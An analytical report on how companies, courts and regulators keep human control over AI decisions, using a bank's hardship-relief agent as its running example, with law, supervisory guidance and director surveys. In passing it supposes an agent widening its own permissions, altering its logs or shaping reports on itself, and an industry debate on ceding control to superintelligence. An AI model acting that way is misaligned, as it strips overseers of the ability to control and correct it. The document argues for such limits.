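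For answerability, the bank needs a named person with enough information and power to have chosen differently. A clerk who must confirm 500 rulings a day has neither, and would take the blame for a system that others bought. An executive who answers for the whole system may meet this requirement better than a clerk on every case. Answerability also matters because, in experiments, people have cheated more when they could delegate the cheating to a machine.

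The idea that people have a claim to a human judgement comes from Weizenbaum, and an automated system's accuracy doesn't settle that claim. A borrower whose partner has just died may want a person to listen, even if the answer is the same. Another may want a correct answer by this evening and find a clerk's questions humiliating. Because people differ, a right to ask for a human decision fits this claim better than a ban on automated decisions, but borrowers can use that right only if they know a machine made the decision.

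People should keep control over the system's own limits, including its payment cap, its access to files, the monitoring of its work and the power to shut it down. Wiener compared the difficulty to that of an ancient slaveholder who wanted a slave to be both intelligent and subservient but could not fully have both. Other safeguards depend on these limits, and a payment cap doesn't restrain an agent that can raise it. There are exceptions, such as a payment system that locks itself after a suspicious login. It is changing its own permissions, but waiting for a person to do so would be worse. A workable rule is that the system may narrow its permissions but never widen them, and must alert someone when it narrows them, because an agent that locks itself on a Friday night leaves borrowers without an answer.

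### Grades between a person's decision and a machine's

A company can choose a level of automation between full human control and full automation. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sets out ten levels, which are still useful for describing what a company has approved.

| Grade | What the system does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: a person does the whole task |
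| 2 to 4 | Offers every option, then a few options, then a single recommendation |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if a person approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless a person objects within a set time |
| 7 to 9 | Acts, and informs people always, then only on request, then only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring people |

If nobody reads the system's message, the action is stopped at grade 5 but goes ahead at grade 6. A board told only that there is a "human in the loop" doesn't know which of these it is approving.

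Parasuraman and colleagues also divide a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and each stage can have its own grade. They advise designers to consider first how a grade affects people's workload, grasp of the situation, complacency and skills, and then the system's reliability and the consequences of errors. Their main example was air traffic control. An AI agent that takes hundreds of steps to finish one job is harder to place on the scale, because it may ask permission for some steps and take others without asking. The grades also describe the formal arrangement, which can differ from what happens in practice. If a clerk approves every recommendation within two seconds, a system at grade 5 works much like one at grade 7.

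### A report, a refusal and a change of permissions

| Criterion | Drafting a report | Refusing hardship relief | Widening the agent's own permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible harm | Rare, if someone reads it first | Yes, once a family loses its home | Possible, through what the agent does next |
| Late detection | Omissions are hard to notice | Likely, as refused borrowers may give up | Likely, if the agent can also alter its logs |
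| Someone must answer | The executive who signs it | A named credit officer | The executive responsible for the agent |
| Claim to a human judgement | No | Yes | No |
| Control over the system's limits | Only if the report is about the agent | No | Yes |

Most reports can safely be automated to a large extent, provided that the person who signs them has checked the facts. A report to the board on an AI agent's own performance needs more care, because directors will use it to decide how much freedom the agent gets. Someone who doesn't depend on the agent should take the report's figures from the original records.

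Before the bank refuses a borrower relief, the agent can gather the borrower's documents and calculate what relief would cost, but an employee should decide whether to refuse. At grade 4, the employee sees the agent's recommendation and may just follow it, so the bank could hide the recommendation until the employee has recorded a view. Staff would then need more time for each case, and the bank can estimate the cost of that time.

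Changes to an agent's permissions should go no higher than grade 4. At grade 4, the agent can ask for access to another set of files, and a person can grant it from an account that the agent cannot use. At grade 5, a person still has to approve the change, but the agent carries it out itself. The agent must therefore already have the power to change its permissions, and only its good behaviour keeps it from using that power without approval.

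### What the law already reserves

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law, comes closest to giving people a legal right to a human judgement. It gives them a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. A refusal of hardship relief would very probably count as significant. The article allows three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must still let the person obtain human intervention, put their case and contest the decision.

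Under European regulators' guidance, a bank can't get around "solely" by adding a clerk as a token reviewer. The reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the outcome. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, holding that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on the score when they decide. So an arrangement formally at grade 4 can fall under Article 22. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article so that the contract exception would apply even where a person could have made the decision. Article 22 covers only decisions about individuals, so it doesn't apply to an agent that changes its own permissions unless such a decision follows.

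Company law reserves some decisions for the board, though legislators wrote it with delegation to other people in mind. Swiss law bars boards from giving away certain duties, including the overall direction of the company and the appointment, dismissal and supervision of its top managers. Delaware, the legal home of many large US companies, requires every director to be a natural person. It also lets directors rely on reports from officers, employees and outside experts whom they reasonably believe to be competent. A law-firm commentary on Mondaq argues that this protection presumes human advisers, so a board relying on AI analysis should do so through people who have checked it and remain accountable for it. A court could interpret the law differently.

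Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, gave an AI system called SKAI a seat and a vote on its board in 2025. Birchall (2026) reports in *Bots in the boardroom* that the country's financial regulator says the appointment breaches national law, and that SKAI remains on the board as a pilot. A headhunter told Birchall that other boards had done the same, but called it "very uncommon". Even if the rules allow only people to vote, an AI system can still gain real authority over a board by framing the board's options.

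In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they set up no means of verifying it. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed to something much broader, that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

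A US framework under Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security, NSM-25, barred agencies from removing humans from actions critical to the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. Trump replaced NSM-25 in June 2026. According to the White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, the replacement orders a new directive on autonomy in weapons and holds commanders accountable at every level. The fact sheet doesn't mention nuclear weapons. Commanders can be held accountable even for attacks that no person chose, so this requirement doesn't rule out weapons that pick their own targets.

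### How many boards are drawing a line, and where the public would

In an article for the World Economic Forum in September 2026, Jørgensen reported that 49% of directors are actively reviewing which board decisions should remain human-led. The figure comes from the *Board Value Index Summer 2026* by Board Intelligence, which employs Jørgensen and sells software and advice to boards. The sample was 405 non-executive directors, chief executives and finance chiefs at organisations with revenues above £50 million in the UK, the US, the Nordic countries and the Middle East (Pantelides, 2026, *Board decision-making under pressure as AI forces leaders into higher-stakes choices*). Some of the "directors" are therefore executives answering for boards that oversee them. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about five percentage points, but there is more uncertainty about what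 the respondents meant.

Jørgensen writes about boards' own decisions, such as whether to buy a competitor. In Birchall's account of the same survey, boards are reviewing which decisions of any kind people should continue to make, which would include those on the bank's hardship requests. The survey also found that 84% of boards had discussed the question, but the discussion may have been slight, since 98% said that quantum computing had come up in some form. About half of these boards say they are working on a line between human and AI decisions, but the figure doesn't show where any of them has drawn it.

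In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), Shao and colleagues surveyed 1,500 US workers about 844 tasks in their own occupations and had 52 AI experts judge what the technology could do. Workers favoured automation for 46% of the tasks, often because it would free up time for more valuable work. They know these tasks well, but they were judging which ones they would like to hand over. People affected by the work, such as someone whose request is refused, might answer differently.

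Friis and Riley (2025), in *Performance or Principle*, asked 2,357 Americans about 940 occupations. People supported automating 30% of them at the current level of AI, and 58% when the researchers described an AI that outperformed people at lower cost. Much of the resistance would therefore fade if AI performed better. Even then, people opposed automating about 12% of occupations, including clergy and caregivers, which is close to Weizenbaum's view. *Why (not) use AI?* (2025) draws a similar distinction in people's written explanations, between reasoning about costs and benefits and reasoning from rules about what is right in itself. Whole occupations are a crude unit for a board, though, because even a hospice nurse's job includes routine tasks such as filling in timesheets.

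In *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025), participants rated particular uses of AI, with higher scores meaning more acceptable. Hiring decisions without human review averaged 2.73, university admissions by AI 2.90, and AI performance reviews that also decide promotions 3.64. Participants thus found AI more acceptable for evaluating current employees than for deciding whom to hire or admit.

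General polls show larger majorities but offer less guidance. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an AP-NORC poll in which about 8 in 10 US adults said it was extremely or very important that the government ensure AI stays under human control. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports a Blue Rose Research poll of just over 2,000 Americans in which 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions. A bank could not use either result to determine whether a hardship request is a major decision. A family about to lose its home would presumably say it is, but a bank that handles hundreds of requests a day might consider it routine.

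### The dispute of November 2026

A public quarrel among AI leaders was vague in the same way. Mills reported, citing people familiar with internal discussions, that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more capable than people. Mills also collected remarks by Amodei, who said in February 2026 that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, and that fully autonomous weapons may eventually be needed to defend democracy if adversaries deploy them first. Anthropic has nevertheless refused two military uses of its own models. Amodei had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. This directly answers the argument from 300 wrongly refused families, because it means accepting extra errors to keep some decisions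 with people.

Rivals took the other side without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, had already told an audience at Harvard that the industry shares a "silent consensus" that machines will take over from people. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said the consensus rests on a feeling that the takeover is inevitable, whether or not it is good. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

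Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He also said the coverage had blurred the difference between AI governing society and AI completing a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He said more automation would save many lives in some of these tasks. He would slow or stop it in other cases, including where AI helps to build the next generation of AI without adequate human supervision, which is close to the criterion about a system's own limits. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) adds his complaint that rivals repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different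 in their products". Axios stood by its reporting.

Outside commentators disagree about how far to believe Amodei's denial that he supports a handover to AI. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with Amodei's public record, but thinks no AI company has a workable plan for keeping people in control of superintelligence. Mowshowitz also points out that people already leave some decisions to AI whenever they use a coding agent.

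These executives compete for the same customers, and their stated positions are closer than the quarrel suggests. None of them says that AI should govern society, and all run companies that build systems to take over more of the work people do. Their disagreement doesn't help much with the decisions most boards face. To the bank, refusing hardship relief is a task that an agent could complete from beginning to end, but the family experiences it as an exercise of power over where they live. Amodei's distinction between tasks and government doesn't settle whether the refusal should be treated as a task or as an exercise of power.

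## What courts and regulators require of leaders who cannot inspect a system

Suppose the bank's agent makes mistakes and thousands of families don't get relief they should have had. Shareholders may sue the directors over the money this costs the bank, but they have to challenge how the directors reached their decision or what they did about later warnings. Bank supervisors may ask how the bank tested the agent, and they look for people in the bank who could find the model's faults and get them fixed. Neither group will normally expect the directors to explain how the model works.

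Much of the case law on directors comes from Delaware, where the Court of Chancery hears these disputes without a jury and the state's Supreme Court hears appeals. Delaware judges treat a board's decision to approve something differently from its failure to monitor it afterwards. Under the business judgment rule, they will not second-guess directors who have no personal stake in a proposal, inform themselves about it and approve it in good faith, even if the result is bad.

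### Relying on experts to approve a system

Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation statute protects directors who rely on other people's reports, but only if they do so in good faith. When they rely on an outside expert, they must also reasonably believe that the matter is within the expert's competence, and someone must have chosen the expert with reasonable care on the company's behalf. Directors don't have to be able to repeat the expert's work, so the statute fits Hardwig's view that a layperson can rationally trust someone who has the evidence.

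An adviser who has tested the agent on the bank's own past requests fits the statute well, but a supplier giving a sales presentation does not, because the bank chose the supplier to sell it a product, not to advise it on whether to buy.

The Delaware Supreme Court set a limit on this protection in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985). Jerome Van Gorkom, chief executive of the railcar-leasing company Trans Union, had negotiated a sale to the financier Jay Pritzker at $55 a share, when the shares traded below $38. On a Thursday, Pritzker demanded an answer by Sunday evening. Van Gorkom called a board meeting for Saturday without telling most of the directors why, and at the meeting he spoke for 20 minutes. The merger agreement arrived too late for anyone to study it. The finance chief told the directors that $55 was at the low end of a fair range, but he had calculated only whether a buyer could finance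 a purchase, not what the company was worth. Nobody asked how Van Gorkom had arrived at the price, which he had himself suggested to Pritzker. The board approved the sale after about two hours.

The court held that the directors had been grossly negligent. Section 141(e) did not protect them, because Van Gorkom knew little about the agreement he was describing and the finance chief had not valued the company. The majority wrote that the statute protects "good faith, not blind, reliance". It also found no emergency to excuse the haste, since the only deadline was the buyer's. John McNeilly, one of two dissenters among the five justices, argued that the directors were experienced businesspeople who knew Trans Union thoroughly and could judge an offer on the spot. That argument is fair for a company the directors had overseen for years, but it would be hard to make for an AI agent they had first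 heard of that morning.

The finance chief's mistake is easy to repeat with AI, because a supplier may present a general safety test as evidence of how the agent will treat the bank's borrowers. A director can catch this without technical knowledge by asking what question the expert set out to answer.

Directors today would be unlikely to pay damages for a meeting like Trans Union's. In 1986 Delaware's legislature let companies add a charter clause that spares directors from damages for carelessness, and most large companies have one. The clause doesn't cover bad faith, so shareholders seeking damages from directors usually have to allege bad faith. One of the main ways to do so is to claim that directors breached their duty of oversight, which concerns what they do after an approval.

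### How the duty of oversight developed

Directors' duty of oversight is also named for Caremark International, a healthcare company that paid about $250 million after prosecutors accused it of paying doctors for referrals. In 1996 Chancellor William Allen, reviewing a settlement of the shareholders' lawsuit, wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for reporting to them on its compliance with the law. He thought the case against Caremark's directors was weak and called such claims possibly the hardest in corporate law to win.

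The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this reasoning in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors can be liable if they utterly fail to set up any reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it, so that they never learn of problems that need their attention. Either way, they must have known that they were not doing their job. The court classed this as disloyalty rather than carelessness, so the charter clause does not protect them. AmSouth, the bank in that case, had paid $50 million because its employees failed to report suspicious transactions, but its directors won because the board had set up a reasonable system for catching such transactions.

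For years judges dismissed nearly all such claims. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that a claim could survive when a board had no system for monitoring its company's most important risk. Blue Bell Creameries made only ice cream, and in 2015 its products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. According to the complaint, executives had seen repeated positive tests for listeria, but the board had no food-safety committee, no regular discussion of safety and no rule requiring executives to pass on such results. The company followed government rules on food safety, and executives told the board about operations in general. The Delaware Supreme Court held that this was not enough, because food safety was "mission critical" and the board itself made no effort to monitor it.

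In January 2023 the Court of Chancery held that officers, like directors, owe a duty of oversight. Shareholders of McDonald's had accused its global head of human resources of ignoring warnings about sexual harassment. An officer's duty normally covers that officer's own area, though one who sees a glaring problem elsewhere may have to report it upwards. This matters for AI because the executive in charge of a system will often hear warnings long before the board does. In March the court dismissed the claims against the company's directors, who had responded to the warnings that reached them.

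### Boeing before and after its reforms

Two rulings about Boeing can be compared unusually directly because the same judge, Morgan Zurn, wrote both. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In September 2021 Zurn let shareholders' claims against the directors go ahead. According to the summary of that ruling in Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026), the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and received no regular reports on it. The complaint also alleged that the directors had failed to respond properly to the first crash, which the court treated as a red flag. The parties settled for $237.5 million, paid to Boeing, and a list of reforms.

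In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew off a 737 MAX 9 at 15,000 feet, and eight people suffered minor injuries. Workers had taken out four bolts to repair rivets, and nobody put them back, recorded the removal or inspected the work. Shareholders sued again. Zurn (2026) dismissed the case, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, on 13 August 2026.

By then the board had a safety committee of independent directors with relevant expertise, which had met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. The board discussed safety at every meeting. Executives aimed to tell the directors about significant incidents within 24 hours or as soon as practicable. The audit committee received a yearly report on compliance risks and how management was addressing each one. The shareholders could not plausibly claim that there was no oversight system, so they argued that the directors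 had ignored the information it provided, and they listed over 95 pages the reports that they considered red flags.

Zurn applied three tests and accepted none of these reports as a red flag. The first test is that the warning must reach the directors. The second is that it must show so clearly that the company is breaking the law or heading for disaster that ignoring it implies a conscious disregard of duty. The third is that the misconduct it points to must resemble what later caused the harm.

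Many of the reports told the board about inexperienced workers and defective parts from a supplier. The judge classed these as business risks, which directors have wide discretion to manage, rather than breaches of law, which they have no discretion to permit. Other reports described debris left inside aircraft or poor control of tools, which the shareholders had not linked to the missing bolts.

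The hardest warning to dismiss was that employees were wrongly certifying manufacturing steps as complete. The rate stayed steady from 2021 to 2023, and management told the board that its efforts had not yet produced meaningful improvement. Zurn treated this as a risk that management was working on, because the reports described causes, training and new tools. The board had also heard that the aviation regulator had sent Boeing letters of investigation and notices of formal action. The shareholders said these concerned missing records of removed parts, a problem similar to the one with the door plug. But they had not shown that the directors knew what the notices were about, so the notices didn't count as a red flag.

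The shareholders also argued that the directors had kept production targets that the factories could not meet safely. The judge found that management changed the targets when problems arose. In April 2022 management forecast 38 aircraft a month by the end of that year, and by December it had pushed this back to mid-2023. A court might see more bad faith in a target that stayed fixed regardless of the safety reports.

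Lawyers disagree about how much the Boeing ruling changes. Yim, Cohen and Weiden, in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, read it as a return to the older view that these claims almost never survive. They contrast it with a 2025 ruling on Regions Bank, whose board allegedly took a year and a half to end an illegal practice while it planned how to replace the revenue. The court in that case held that several weak warnings could add up to a red flag, and that the delay supported an inference of bad faith. Larkin, Bookout and Bannon, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*, read the Boeing decision as applying the traditional standard to a board that was paying attention. Both groups work at firms that advise companies, and both recommend that boards review their monitoring.

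Both Boeing rulings came before any trial, so neither establishes whether the board oversaw safety well. The judge had to decide only whether the complaint, read in the plaintiffs' favor, showed that the directors were likely enough to be liable that they could not impartially decide whether the company should sue. Meanwhile, an audit by the aviation regulator after the door plug incident listed 97 alleged breaches at Boeing, and accident investigators found systemic problems in its production. A board can therefore pass the legal test while the company has serious production problems. Courts also mainly see companies where something has gone badly wrong, so their rulings can't show how many boards with similar committees prevented an accident.

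### Applying the rulings to AI

These cases are about ice cream, aircraft, harassment and banking, so applying them to AI relies on analogy. Mission-critical risks differ between companies. For an AI developer that sells little besides access to its models, a dangerous model looks a lot like listeria at Blue Bell. For the bank, an agent that makes decisions about thousands of homes might pose a mission-critical risk, but a tool that transcribes meetings would not.

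| What the bank's directors hear about the agent | How a Delaware court would probably treat it |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because nobody has to report on it | A possible failure to set up a system, if the agent is mission critical |
| Its error rate is above target, and executives are retraining it | A business risk that management is handling |
| A regulator has written to the bank, on a subject the report leaves out | Weak evidence that the directors knew of a breach |
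| It refuses some borrowers on grounds the law forbids, and nobody plans to stop it | A red flag |
| The same, and the board keeps it running for a year to protect the savings | Evidence of bad faith, as at Regions Bank |

The directors need to know what the agent is doing to borrowers, whether that is legal, and who is dealing with it. None of this requires them to inspect the model. A developer's board can ask the same questions about a model it is about to release.

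But the three tests for a red flag work best when engineers can trace a system's faults. Suppose the agent misreads letters written in Spanish and, a year later, wrongly refuses self-employed borrowers. Both failures might have the same cause inside the model, but if nobody can find it, shareholders will struggle to show that the first was a warning of the second. The less anyone can explain a system, the harder it may be to hold directors liable for ignoring its early mistakes. A prudent board would treat an unexplained failure as more worrying than an explained one, although the law gives it little reason to.

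### Company law outside the United States

Directors in the UK, Canada, New Zealand and India must act in the company's best interests. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which looks mainly at companies adopting AI in these countries, argues that this duty is broad enough to cover AI but notes that it is rarely enforced, with few shareholders getting as far as court. The paper is mostly concerned with what directors owe to employees whom AI replaces. That depends on how a country defines the company's interests, and the paper describes four definitions, which range from putting shareholders first to weighing the interests of everyone with a stake in the company.

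In the UK, directors must promote the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders, while having regard to the interests of employees and others. A British board that replaced its hardship staff with an AI agent would have to consider those employees' interests, but it could still go ahead, and the employees would have almost no way to enforce the duty. According to the paper, reputation and public expectations are therefore likely to restrain boards more than lawsuits do. This duty affects whose interests directors weigh when deciding whether to adopt a system, but it gives them little help in finding out whether the system works.

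### How US bank supervisors taught banks to challenge models

Bank supervisors have dealt for longer than most with leaders who rely on systems they cannot inspect. In April 2011 two US bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued guidance on the use of models. Bankers know this guidance as SR 11-7. A third, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), adopted it in 2017. Banks used statistical models to approve loans, value investments and measure risk, and the executives who acted on the results often had very different backgrounds from the people who built the models.

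The guidance relied on effective challenge. The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* defines this as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. It depends on three conditions:

- **Incentives.** Challengers should be separate from the people who build the model, and the bank should pay and promote them for finding faults.
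- **Competence.** They need technical skill and should also know the business that uses the model.
- **Influence.** They need explicit authority, standing in the organisation and support from senior management.

Reviewers' influence is the easiest thing for directors to check. The FDIC suggests looking for a pattern of cases in which a review led the bank to change a model or how it used one. Directors could ask for a list of such cases from the past two years. An empty list probably means that the reviewers are weak or that nobody listens to them, though it might mean that the models were excellent. The guidance also warns against relying on a model's users to criticise it, since they rarely challenge a result that benefits them. For example, a collections department that saves money on every refusal is unlikely to complain that the agent refuses too often.

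Competent challengers carry out what the guidance calls validation, which has three parts. To evaluate conceptual soundness, they examine the model's design, assumptions and data. In ongoing monitoring, they check that the inputs are still accurate and that customers or products haven't changed, and they compare the model with alternatives. They also track how often staff overrule the model, because a high rate often means it needs revision. In outcomes analysis, they compare the model's results with what happened.

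Suppose the bank expects 2% of the agent's proposed refusals to be wrong, and experienced staff re-examine 500 of them. They should find about 10 wrong ones, though the number would usually vary between 4 and 16 by chance. If they find 18, the bank should investigate, and limit the agent's work until it knows more.

Conceptual soundness is hard to assess in large AI models because their developers can't fully explain why the design produces its results. Monitoring and outcomes analysis need only the inputs, the outputs and a reliable record of what happened. The supervisors had already faced a milder form of this problem when suppliers kept their code secret. They told banks in that position to rely more on comparisons with other models and on sensitivity analysis, in which reviewers make small changes to the inputs and see whether the output changes more than it should. For example, the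 bank could give the agent the same hardship request twice, with the documents in a different order. If the agent grants one version and refuses the other, the directors have learned something important about it without looking inside it. The supervisors also expected banks to plan for losing a supplier's model altogether.

The 2011 guidance made the board ultimately responsible for how the bank managed the risks of its models, although directors could delegate the work to executives. The board or its delegates approved the bank's policies on models and reviewed them every year. Executives had to report regularly on significant risks from individual models and from all of them combined, and directors had to make sure the total stayed within what they were willing to accept. Internal audit checked whether reviewers really challenged the models, including whether they had the right incentives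 to report faults.

### The 2026 replacement and its gap

On 17 April 2026 the three supervisors replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve announced in *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps effective challenge and the three parts of validation. Challengers still need expertise, independence and enough standing to bring about change. Reviewers who can't evaluate a model's theory may instead use interpretability measures or compare the model with others, which would suit AI well.

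But a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance covers other kinds of AI, such as a conventional model that scores loan applications, but not the hardship agent. The supervisors leave each bank to choose controls for the excluded systems in line with its general risk management. The best-developed official method for challenging models therefore doesn't formally cover the ones that directors can inspect least. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that bankers have to sort out many of the problems of agentic AI themselves.

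The new text is also weaker in other ways. It no longer mentions a bank's board of directors. The supervisors expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they won't criticise a bank for not following it, though they can still act against illegal or unsafe practices. It also lets a bank use a model before validation is complete if, for instance, the bank has an urgent business need. The people concerned must know the model's limitations, and the bank must add suitable controls, such as limits on the model's use. The 2011 guidance allowed early use as well, but mainly where a bank lacked the data to validate the model in advance. An executive trying to meet a customer's deadline can now more easily cite the text to justify using a model early.

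The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said a request for information about how banks use AI, including generative and agentic systems, would come "in the near future". In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described this request as planned. A bank can still apply effective challenge to its agent in the meantime, and the 2011 text remains the more useful guide to what a board should ask for.

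### European duties on boards and on human overseers

EU law requires directors to know more than Delaware law does. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Article 5 makes a firm's management body, the EU's term for its board or boards, ultimately responsible for risks from information technology. Members must keep their knowledge of those risks up to date, including through regular training, and must approve the firm's policy on outside technology suppliers.

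NIS2, a cybersecurity directive, covers sectors such as energy, transport and health. Article 20 requires management bodies to approve and oversee their organisation's security measures and to take training. They can be held liable if the organisation breaks the rules. Although neither law is specifically about AI, both would cover an agent that runs on a supplier's computers and reads customers' files, at least where its failures are technical or let intruders in. They largely don't cover an agent that works as intended but treats borrowers unfairly.

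The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness, so the hardship agent might well be one. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, guard against automation bias (the tendency to follow a system's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong), overrule the system and stop it. Under Article 26, a company that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. The company must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it finds a serious risk.

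These conditions resemble effective challenge, but the AI Act requires overseers who can refuse a system's output or switch it off, whereas the bank guidance called for reviewers who could change the model. The Act puts the duties on the company without naming its directors, and it doesn't require anyone to explain the model's inner workings.

Most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). A bank that introduces a hardship agent now therefore has more than a year before Articles 14 and 26 bind it. It could use that time to find out whether its overseers ever overrule the agent.

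### Do these duties reward paperwork?

Lawyers have more or less advised directors that the safest course is to produce documents. After the first Boeing ruling, the law firm Weil Gotshal (2021) suggested that, for litigation, documenting safety oversight in a form the company could show to shareholders was perhaps even more important than carrying it out. Debevoise notes that Boeing's records helped its directors in 2026 because they gave a diagnosis, a responsible person and a response for each risk. But a board could assemble such records while the underlying problem remained, as it did with Boeing's false certifications.

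Boeing's directors were better protected from liability because the reports mentioned the regulator's notices without describing their subject. Executives who want to shield a board therefore have some reason to keep bad news vague, and directors have some reason not to ask about it. A board would risk liability for having no reporting system if it avoided reports altogether, but it runs little risk if it receives many imprecise ones.

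The main reply, from Zurn, is that if every report of a problem counted against the directors who received it, thorough reporting would become evidence of disloyalty, and boards would have reason to want less of it. Blue Bell's directors had no such reports, and they didn't learn about the listeria in time to act. Records also help shareholders, who can demand them and look for warnings that the board ignored. And someone has to gather the facts for a report, so even a director who wants only legal protection has to arrange some real monitoring.

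This is a good defence of a lenient liability rule. Making directors pay personally whenever their efforts failed might drive careful people off boards, and AI systems will fail in ways nobody foresaw. But this defence doesn't show that the reports make a company safer. A signed certification can provide even less assurance than a report. Knight Capital, a trading firm, had its chief executive's annual certification of its risk controls when a software error cost it more than $400 million in 2012.

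The bank supervisors' idea of influence gives directors a better standard than the one courts hold them to. For each warning about the agent, the board can ask what the bank changed and whether the relevant number improved afterwards. At Boeing, the answer on false certifications would have been a lot of training and no improvement in three years. That record didn't amount to bad faith under Delaware law, but it would have given the directors grounds to insist on a different remedy, or on slower production until one worked.

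## What surveys and company filings show about directors' knowledge of AI

Any director of the bank can ask what changed after a warning about its AI agent, but it takes some knowledge of AI to tell a good answer from an evasive one. Many directors say their boards don't have enough of that knowledge.

### What directors say about their own boards

PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026) covers about 600 directors of US public companies. When asked to pick up to three skills their board needs to strengthen to improve its oversight, 71% picked AI. Only 27% called specialised expertise, in fields such as AI or cybersecurity, very important in choosing the next director, compared with 81% for fit with the board's culture. Directors could want more AI skills without recruiting for them if their boards plan to train current members, though 55% want at least one colleague replaced.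 Of the directors who want someone replaced, 39% give insufficient expertise as a reason, up from 21% a year earlier, and only 36% say their board considers skill gaps when it plans for successors.

Estimates of how much boards know about AI vary with who answers. The Conference Board's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026) includes a survey of 130 executives, of whom 23% called their board highly fluent in AI, 51% moderately fluent and 25% barely fluent or not at all. Axios' *AI gaps in the boardroom are becoming a reputational risk* (2026) cites a McKinsey survey in which 66% of directors said their boards had little or no knowledge of AI. Some of the gap is probably due to wording, since people may describe the same level of knowledge as either moderate fluency or limited knowledge. Morrison (2026) adds in *AI Governance* that the 130 executives work in governance, sustainability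 and corporate citizenship. Some of them presumably help to brief the board they were rating.

These surveys asked directors to rate their own knowledge, and none tested it. A director who has read two articles may give a higher rating than a computer scientist who modestly ticks "moderate". PwC and McKinsey also sell advice to companies, so they gain if directors feel unprepared. This may influence which questions the firms ask, though it doesn't make the figures wrong. A more useful survey would give directors a supplier's test report and count how many notice that the test doesn't address the question before the board.

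Survey results on how often boards discuss AI depend even more on wording. The consulting firm Protiviti and BoardProspects, a recruitment marketplace for directors, surveyed 772 directors and senior executives worldwide in late 2025. Protiviti's *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting* (2026) reports that 26% of boards discuss AI at every meeting. In the *2025 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* (2025) from NACD, a US directors' association, more than 62% of directors said they set aside time for the full board to discuss AI. A board that discussed AI only once a year could count towards the second figure but not the first.

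Protiviti emphasises that 63% of organisations reporting high returns on AI discuss it at every board meeting, compared with 13% of those reporting low returns. It presents this as a sign that board oversight sets the high-return organisations apart. But successful projects also give boards more to discuss, and the same people reported both the discussions and the returns. Returns are also a poor measure of oversight, because a bank's AI agent could earn high returns by wrongly refusing customers hardship relief.

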